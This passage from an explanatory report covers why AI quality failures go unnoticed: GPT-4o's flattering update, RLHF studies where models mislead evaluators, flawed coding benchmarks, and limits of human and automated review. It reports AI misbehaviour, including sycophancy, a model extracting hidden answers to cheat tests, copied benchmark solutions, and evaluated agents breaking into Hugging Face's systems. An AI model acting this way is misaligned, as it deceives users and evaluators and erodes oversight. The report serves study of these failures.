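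The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A fault that users liked

A user who shows ChatGPT a poor business plan and is told it is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. A thumbs-up records that the user liked the answer, so the score rises whether the model has become more useful or more flattering. The A/B tests couldn't serve as an independent check because they relied on similar evidence to the training: thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who enjoyed the flattery also had no reason to complain.

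Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone rating feedback on a stranger's business plan would have less reason to enjoy the praise and could more easily recognise flattery, though such raters have weaknesses too.

People who weren't the target of the flattery could recognise it from a single answer and object, which helps explain why OpenAI found the fault within three days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the reversal to such complaints. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a very low reporting rate would have produced many complaints. By 30 April, Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, had heard from several journalists who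 wanted to cover the story. OpenAI was also watching a single release with a known date, whereas Anthropic's engineers had to separate three overlapping faults in Claude.

The delay was three days only if the failure began with the April release. The Star (2025), which reprinted the same investigation, reports that one of the first signs came in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were delighted, so a count of complaints would have missed them. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's rollback returned users to a March version that also had sycophancy problems. If that milder sycophancy was already a quality failure, the failure began weeks before the April release and continued after the rollback.

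### More convincing without being more correct

An outsider can at least recognise flattery. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval can also make wrong answers harder to recognise, even for careful people with no stake in the answers.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, the developers' usual reward came from either a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments or a general one trained on votes from the Chatbot Arena website. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training. Readers had three minutes for each question and programmers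 had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only cases that both versions of the model got wrong, so its figures aren't an effect of the trained model attempting harder questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

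Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the change was in the answers rather than the evaluators' effort. The trained model cited invented statistics that sounded relevant, while the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsense. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the evaluator accepted only the trained model's program. A developer who spot-checked a few answers could easily have made the same mistake.

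### How far the result holds

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the experiment. They found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred words during training, which left too little information to answer the question in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so their scores couldn't reflect whether an argument matched it. In the reruns, the trained models each picked one letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

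Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, but had stayed near chance in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full passage explains most of the gain in accuracy, and the original decline seems to have also depended on other details of the setup.

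The critics didn't repeat the human study or the other two versions of the experiment, so they haven't shown that people would judge the corrected model's answers accurately. The programming result has also held up better. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long document either. The second argument has some force, since many companies rely on hurried raters. But a hurried rater can still look up a passage occasionally, and most developers would try to give the model the text it needs.

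The model in the original experiment was like a support worker whose target is too high to meet by solving tickets. It usually couldn't work out the right answer, so the main way left to raise its score was to argue more persuasively. When the full passage was available, correct answers and higher scores went together. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of what approval training does when neither the model nor the evaluator can check the facts. It provides little information about how often that happens in commercial training.

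### Ratings after the consequences

In ordinary RLHF, someone who rates advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses *hindsight simulation*, which shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. This is similar to deferred pay, which employees receive only once the results of their work are known, except that training doesn't have to wait for real outcomes.

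In the main test, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a shopping chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' true features. After the conversation, the customer buys something or leaves. A separate language model then checks whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement, and the simulated customer rates the chatbot only after this check. Training then uses these ratings as usual.

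Liang and colleagues also measured how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while this measure fell below zero. In one case it falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

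The researchers then tested the two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Participants could also return the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
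| Purchases returned | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have slightly preferred the chatbot whose customers returned most of their purchases. The participants chose from a few fixed questions and read answers prepared in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real shop. Both kinds of training also used ratings from language models, so the study compares early and late ratings from a simulated customer. The large differences in the table, however, come from real people.

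For the method to work, the chatbot must not be able to influence the simulator. Liang and colleagues generate the outcome without using the chatbot's description of the product, so a false claim about 8K resolution may persuade the customer to buy but can't make the simulated television better. They argue that this protection remains even if the simulator is the chatbot's own underlying model and makes mistakes, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the outcome.

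The simulator also needs enough information about the consequences. This was easy to provide in the shop, where a table listed every feature. At the support desk, a simulator would need to include the fact that a software update had moved the export menu. If it relied on the same outdated manual as the chatbot, it would show the instructions working, and the wrong answer would get high hindsight ratings. Even in the shop, showing the rater only part of the outcome left a larger gap between satisfaction and real benefit than showing all of it. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

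The effects of flattery would be even harder to simulate, because they depend on what a person does over weeks or months. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Real ratings collected later would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but each training round would have to wait for them. Even then, the people who wrote those delighted emails in March might still have given ChatGPT top marks in April.

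## AI agents scored by tests and completed tasks

Developers can score an AI agent that writes code by running automated tests on its work instead of asking people whether they like it, because a program either gives the right result for a particular input or it doesn't. They use these scores to compare models and to train them. The scores don't depend on whether a rater is flattered or impatient, but the tests still cover only part of what the principal wants.

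### From a task to a pass mark

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of tests that OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem began when somebody reported a bug or asked for a feature. A developer then proposed a change to the code, called a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers accepted, or "merged", it. The agent gets the original report or request and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own solution, called a patch.

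OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades an agent's patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests. It gets credit for a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems for which it gets credit.

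Each step leaves something out. Suppose the support desk's company asks an agent to repair the export of old invoices. The written task may not mention that accountants need the dates in a certain format, because everyone at the company knows it. The tests may try only three old invoices, none with a refund. The grader records only a pass or a fail, so a tidy repair gets the same mark as one that nobody can maintain. A score of 80 per cent over many tasks doesn't show how long people spent making the passing work usable.

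Let $q$ be the share of patches that the maintainers would accept, $a$ the chance that an acceptable patch passes the tests, and $b$ the chance that an unacceptable one does. Then

$$\text{score} = aq + b(1-q).$$

Suppose 40 per cent of an agent's patches are acceptable ($q$), and the tests pass 90 per cent of the acceptable patches ($a$) and 40 per cent of the unacceptable ones ($b$). The agent's score is 60 per cent. If $q$ falls to 30 per cent while $b$ rises to 47 per cent, the score is still about 60 per cent. A developer who trains an agent on test results rewards unacceptable patches that pass as much as acceptable ones, so $b$ may well rise.

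### What maintainers would accept

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with a fuller review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that passed, one didn't correctly do what the task asked, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch usable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for the whole task.

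That sample was small, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and the two projects have unusually high standards. A second study published in March, METR (2026), addressed some of these limitations. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

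The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR treats that rate as a score of 100 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would therefore score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the test score was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score.

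A model's score can improve more than its work does. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose. Many of the newer model's patches passed tests that the older model's had failed, but the maintainers rejected them for poor code quality. In the formula, $b$ had risen and $q$ had hardly changed. It is much less certain whether the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is widening generally, and the trend isn't statistically significant among the models that led the field when they came out.

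METR doesn't claim that the models can't satisfy maintainers. Each agent had a single attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. Dividing by 68 per cent assumes that the maintainers' strictness affects human and AI patches in the same proportion. Newer models may do better. The study is good evidence that a test score of 60 per cent doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60 per cent of real requests, but a company can't use it to work out its own figure.

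Poor code quality also takes a long time to detect. If the program works, a badly organised patch does no harm until a developer has to change that part of the code, perhaps a year later, and the change takes two days instead of a morning. That developer may not know that an agent wrote the patch.

### Scores that depend on spotting cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task as intended. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

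Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if evaluators exclude the tasks on which it cheated. Tasks of that length could therefore be beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly at it, depending on how evaluators treat cheating. This choice made a very large difference to the measured time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol.

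| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. An evaluator that looked only at pass marks would have reported the result in the last row.

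Even the first row depends on catching the cheating, because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that this model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected failures is ambiguous in the same way as the fall in upheld complaints against the Los Angeles police. Readers also have to rely partly on OpenAI's restraint, because its legal and communications staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

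In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an investigation published that August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

### Correct work that fails the tests

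Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation. In one case, the solution had to include a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

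These percentages apply to problems that a strong model had struggled with, so they would be lower for the whole benchmark. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of all 500 even if every other problem was sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, was confident in a lower figure of 5 to 10 per cent. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. The last two results don't necessarily conflict, because a flawed test causes a visible error only when someone submits a correct solution that it doesn't allow for.

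A model that has already seen the answer can pass a flawed test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Further gains on the benchmark might therefore have reflected memorization more than programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, 18 months after publishing the benchmark.

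OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks among 731, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Most types of fault made tasks unfairly hard, but some tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The two reviews differed most on this fault, which the engineers reported in 9.4 per cent of tasks and the automated review in 4.1 per cent.

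Pass rates on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have passed some of these by correctly guessing what the tests required, and others by copying solutions. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

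Good patches that fail and bad patches that pass can partly cancel out in the score, which makes the errors harder to notice. A benchmark with many of both can give the same score as an accurate one. A rising score gave OpenAI little reason to inspect SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI says it questioned the tests after progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

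### Reviewers who check and still miss the fault

A company could have people review the agent's work in addition to running tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the attention and skill that reviewing requires, so human review protects less than it seems to. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

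*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find faults that tests miss. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent fault that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

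One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who reran the supplied example or tested a cancelled charge would probably see nothing wrong. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result, or 39 per cent. The table shows how far they got.

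| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent fault | 71 |
| Participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| Participant fixed the fault | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two faults without going through all of these stages. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so a record of a review would have been almost useless for telling good reviews from bad ones. In five tasks, participants had the proof but didn't realize what it meant.

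Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had found the fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Typing speed and mouse movement didn't distinguish success from failure either. Participants did spend longer on tasks where they found the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a fault after finding it. If a manager made review time a target, reviewers would also soon meet it by leaving the window open without reviewing.

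Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants did better in the second half of the session, after they had seen their results from the first. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, people become more vigilant after a visible failure, but less so again when the agent usually succeeds. However, only six people had a correct task in between.

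The 39 per cent isn't a reliable estimate for professional code review, because the exercises were small, with planted faults and nothing at stake, and the success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. Developers who know a project well would recognise some faults at once, but they would also have far more code to read. The weak relationship between confidence and success seems more likely to hold in professional review, though a study of 36 people can't establish that.

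### Live systems whose figures look healthy

Agents in regular use produce other numbers, such as error rates, response times and completed tasks. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes seven ways in which live systems failed while these figures looked normal. Pandey judges that standard measures miss four entirely and detect the other three only partly or late.

In one case, a system mistook one client for another with similar details. Each later step passed its own check because it was correct for the wrong client, and nobody noticed odd patterns in the decisions for several days. In another case, a recommendation system trained to attract clicks drifted towards repetitive, sensational material. Clicks rose and the accuracy figures stayed stable, while signs of users' long-term satisfaction declined. Detection took several weeks, partly because different teams owned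 the long-term figures and looked at them less often.

These cases illustrate the process well but are weak evidence of how common it is. They are brief accounts by a single author, who also proposes his own monitoring system as the remedy. His list would also have left out any failure that ordinary measures caught on the first day.

In a third case, a service sometimes responded too slowly. When it did, the system filled in old or default values that looked valid instead of reporting an error, and wrongly approved some requests as a result. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) reproduces this kind of failure in a small experiment. An AI agent had to decide how much stock to order, and the best quantity depended on the unit price, which was sometimes out of date in the agent's records.

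In the valid run of the pilot, which covered 100 cases, the agent acted on the stale price 42 per cent of the time, close to the 43 per cent expected of a perfect calculator that couldn't see how old the price was. The agent never flagged a problem with the data. A second model then judged how suspicious the agent's transcripts were. It scored 0.500 at distinguishing transcripts with bad orders from those with good ones, the score expected from guessing.

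Nothing the agent could see showed how old the price was, so the error wasn't a failure of intelligence. With an earlier, vaguer prompt, the agent made no such errors, but only because it mostly ignored the price. In a larger follow-up with four models, faults visible only in a record's background information led to costly orders in 60 per cent of cases with the cheapest model and 62 per cent with the most expensive.

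The task was artificial, the pilot cost about five dollars to run, and the main result is nearly true by design, since a reader can't detect an error from records that contain no sign of it. The result still matters for companies that rely on one model to check another's transcripts. Such a judge can catch a careless calculation or an invented summary, but when it sees the same records as the agent, it lacks the same information. In the follow-up, a checker that saw only the records' contents missed every stale price but caught every superseded record, because the newer record was also present and contradicted the old one.

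### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against a hidden fall in quality comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

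Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI use had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces, the obvious way to game this target, would have shrunk it. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, but rose when each developer started using AI. New features increased faster than pull requests in general, and longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These findings are quite strong evidence that developers weren't just inflating the count, although He and colleagues point out that they don't show what the extra code was worth.

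The usual signs of trouble didn't appear either. The share of pull requests the company merged drifted from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in at least one of these measures.

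A slow decline in quality might have gone undetected, because the review process was changing at the same time. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to deal with.

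The merge rate depends on how carefully people review the code as well as how good it is. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes are bad and reviewers reject nine of them. The merge rate is 91 per cent, and one bad change gets through. If 20 are bad and busier reviewers still reject only nine, the merge rate is still 91 per cent, but 11 bad changes get through.

Reverts are delayed because developers must first notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests was growing by an average of almost 9 per cent a month. If reverts typically came three months after the original change, the company would be comparing them with a total that had grown by 29 per cent since then. The proportion of changes that developers eventually undid could then rise by more than a quarter while the reported revert rate stayed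 flat.

The two-week window for bug fixes is also too short to catch a fault like the one in the invoice instructions, which the customer discovered after 40 days. Over the longer term, bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests at the same level of AI use. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker.

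These results come from one company with generous access to AI tools and enthusiastic management, so the gains are probably larger than most companies would see. The decline in human review may be more general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests with and without detectable AI use. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but the code could also have needed fewer corrections, or automated reviewers could have already made the routine points.

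## What shortens the delay, and what it costs

A principal can inspect the work directly instead of waiting for complaints or reverts. The support manager could read a few closed tickets every week, and the company that doubled its output could have engineers re-read a random sample of last quarter's changes. But inspection costs money each time and usually finds nothing, so it helps to know how much it shortens the delay.

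### Inspecting 500 answers a day

In the earlier AI service example, a faulty update spoiled 0.8 per cent of 100,000 answers a day, and complaints rose from 200 to 208 a day. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days, the simple formula gave a delay of about 44 days.

Now the company also pays people to check 500 randomly chosen answers a day. About 1 per cent of answers are bad even when nothing new is wrong, so the inspectors find an average of 5 bad answers a day before the update and 9 afterwards. With the same false-alarm rate, the formula gives

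$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{9\ln\dfrac{9}{5} - (9-5)} \approx 5.4 \text{ days}.$$

By then the update has spoiled about 4,300 answers, compared with 35,000 if the company waits for complaints. Four extra bad answers stand out when the usual number is five, whereas eight extra complaints are hard to see among 200. Checking about 60 answers a day would provide as much evidence as all the complaints from 100,000 requests. Random sampling also avoids the problem that complaints arrive in waves.

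Inspectors make mistakes, however. If they recognise only half of the bad answers, the daily count rises from 2.5 to 4.5, and detection takes about 11 days. Wrongly flagging good answers can delay detection more. Inspectors who recognise every bad answer but also flag 3 per cent of the good ones would need about 19 days, because the false flags make the increase harder to notice. Inspectors will never detect some faults by reading, such as instructions for a menu that has since moved.

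At five minutes per answer, this inspection takes almost 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than five people.

### Random and scheduled inspections

Inspection can also change how people work, and the best timing depends on whether the principal mainly wants to learn about quality or to influence it. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose quality is either high or low. Its income depends on its reputation, and each inspection makes its true quality public. Effort raises the chance of high quality, but the effect fades. If $T$ is the time until the next inspection, the firm keeps working hard only if, at every moment,

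$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(r+\lambda)T}\right] \ge q, \qquad q = \frac{k(r+\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the firm discounts the future, $\lambda$ is how quickly quality changes and $k$ is the cost of effort. In words, the next inspection must be likely enough to come soon.

On a fixed schedule, the firm is most tempted to slack off just after an inspection. The principal therefore has to choose a gap short enough for that moment, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the time. Random inspections at a constant rate keep the incentive equally strong throughout. The longest workable fixed gap and the necessary random rate are

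$$\tau = \frac{1}{r+\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{q}, \qquad m = (r+\lambda)\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

In one example, Varas and colleagues use $r = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 0.2$. If time is in years, maintaining full effort requires a scheduled inspection every 1.4 years or a random one every 3.2 years on average, which is fewer than half as many inspections.

Random timing is wasteful if the principal mainly wants information. An inspector who returns a week after the last visit will not learn much, because quality has had little time to change. Regular reviews, such as aircraft safety checks, work best when information matters most or inspections are cheap. When maintaining quality takes a lot of effort or inspections are expensive, random inspections are better. A principal who needs both information and effort may do best to leave recently inspected firms alone for a fixed period, then inspect some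 of them and put the rest in a pool for random inspection.

If a support manager read replies every Friday afternoon, staff would probably write good replies on Fridays. The AI service's deployed model has no reputation to protect, and the daily check is mainly for learning about the quality of its answers. The company can therefore keep a regular schedule as long as it picks the answers at random.

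The model assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth, that large fines are impossible, and that the agent can't report its own failures. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), agents can disclose their failures, and scheduled inspections then achieve the most compliance. The principal suspends inspections while an agent is reporting a problem, which presumably makes disclosure less unpleasant.

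Inspectors can also use complaints to decide when to inspect. Varas and colleagues note that restaurant hygiene inspections often follow a customer's complaint, and in an extension of their model, bad news often leads to more frequent inspections.

The principal must also decide who inspects whom. *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, 2002) shows that if an inspector's errors tend to go in the same direction, each inspector should look at several workers. A strict inspector then marks all of them down, and the principal can still compare them. This advantage disappears if the inspector reports only a combined figure. An AI company could similarly give each inspector a mixture of answers from the old and new versions and record each version's results separately.

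### Measures that agents don't know about

Inspectors' marks become another target once they affect pay or promotion. If workers know that inspectors check for a greeting, an apology and a link to the manual, they can include all three and still not answer the customer's question. Keeping the criteria secret may not prevent this, because workers can learn a lot from how the organisation treats them.

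*Ability, Adverse Learning and Agency Costs* (Frank and Obloj, 2009) studies branch managers at a large Polish bank for 13 months after it introduced a new bonus plan. Managers earned more for each new loan customer and could choose some loan sizes and interest rates. The bank kept parts of the plan secret, including how it set each branch's monthly target. Good sales in one month tended to raise later targets.

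Managers offered lower interest rates when they were behind their targets, and smaller loans once they had qualified for the bonus. Frank and Obloj estimate that these choices cost the bank between 3 and 12 per cent of its potential profit, depending on the benchmark. For managers who had worked out more of the hidden rules, the loss was 2 percentage points higher and the rate of bad loans was 0.7 points higher. Across all managers, the loss grew by 4 points over the 13 months. The study covers only one bank, and its figures depend on an estimate of how customers would have responded to other interest rates. But the growing loss suggests that managers learned to exploit the plan faster than they learned to sell loans profitably.

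Managers could infer the bank's hidden rules because the rules affected their targets and pay. People can learn much less about a hidden measure that has no consequences for them. The secret quality checks in the Chinese factories had no such consequences, and a support manager could use similar checks to judge whether the ticket target itself is causing harm. But workers can't improve in response to criticism they never hear, and they may feel betrayed if they find out about the checks.

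AI developers can keep a set of questions out of training but still use it too often. If 20 candidate versions are equally good, and results on the withheld test vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring version will score nearly two points above the average by luck. Developers who repeatedly choose the top scorer are optimising for the withheld test without training on it. They therefore need to look at the results sparingly and replace the questions from time to time, which is expensive if experts have to write them.

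### Releasing an update slowly

A company can limit the harm from a fault by releasing an update to a small group first. If 5 per cent of the AI service's requests go to the new version, a fault in 0.8 per cent of answers spoils 40 answers a day. Inspectors who check 500 of that group's answers still need about 5.4 days to detect it, but by then it has spoiled about 210 answers instead of 4,300.

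Complaints are almost useless at this stage. The group normally makes 10 complaints a day, and the fault raises this to 10.4, an increase that would take more than two years to detect by the same formula. A slow release without inspection could therefore give the company false confidence. Comparing the group with users who still have the old version does help correct for weekends and rising expectations, since these affect both groups.

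Some faults take time to appear, so the company also has to wait before extending the update to everyone. If failures take an average of 30 days to show, only 20 per cent of those from a two-week trial will have appeared by the end of it, compared with 55 per cent for an eight-week trial. A longer trial delays the improvements for everyone else, which would be a poor choice if the update repairs a security flaw. Slow release also works only for changes that the company treats as risky. Anthropic's misrouting fault affected few requests until a routine change to server traffic caused it to affect many more.

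### Letting a doubt stop a release

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts. A company could instead let a tester's serious objection stop a release until someone has investigated it, even if the tester can't quantify the problem.

The main drawback of letting testers object to updates is that they will sometimes object to sound ones. If 5 in 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 10 per cent of the sound ones, they will stop three faulty updates and nine or ten sound ones. That may be acceptable if an objection means two more days of testing, but not if it means abandoning the update. Asking testers for an example of the behaviour they object to would help, because colleagues could then look for it in other conversations.

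The GPT-4o case is also weaker evidence for this rule than it appears. It became famous because the testers were right, and similar doubts about harmless updates would have attracted little attention. The rule fails if the person who judges objections has a release date to meet. The company would do better to give that job to someone who doesn't benefit from the launch, and to record which objections turned out to be justified.

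### More complaints, and better records

The AI service could also detect the fault sooner by making it easier for users to complain. If about 3 per cent of affected users complained instead of 1 per cent, and baseline complaints stayed the same, complaints alone would reveal the fault as quickly as 500 daily inspections. A button beside each answer would cost far less than five inspectors. More realistically, complaints about other things would also increase. If both kinds tripled, the delay would be about 15 days, and someone would have to read 600 complaints a day.

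Workers also need a way to report problems. At the telecommunications company with the false sales figures, a reporting channel outside the unit's chain of command might have revealed the deception within weeks. People would also have used it to pursue personal grudges, and it would have been useless if senior managers had passed each report back to the unit for comment.

Complaints are more useful if the company can connect them to recent changes. To do this, it has to record the software version, server and settings behind every answer, and keep a dated list of all changes, including routine ones. Engineers can then check whether complaints are concentrated among the requests a change affected. This can shorten the delay from weeks to less than a day, as the earlier calculation for misrouted requests showed.

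However, if a company tests 50 harmless changes and accepts a one-in-20 risk of wrongly blaming each, it can expect to blame two or three. If it makes several changes on the same day, it may be unable to tell which one caused a problem unless it can reverse them one at a time. A thief or a curious employee could also misuse a detailed record that links a complaint to a private conversation.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

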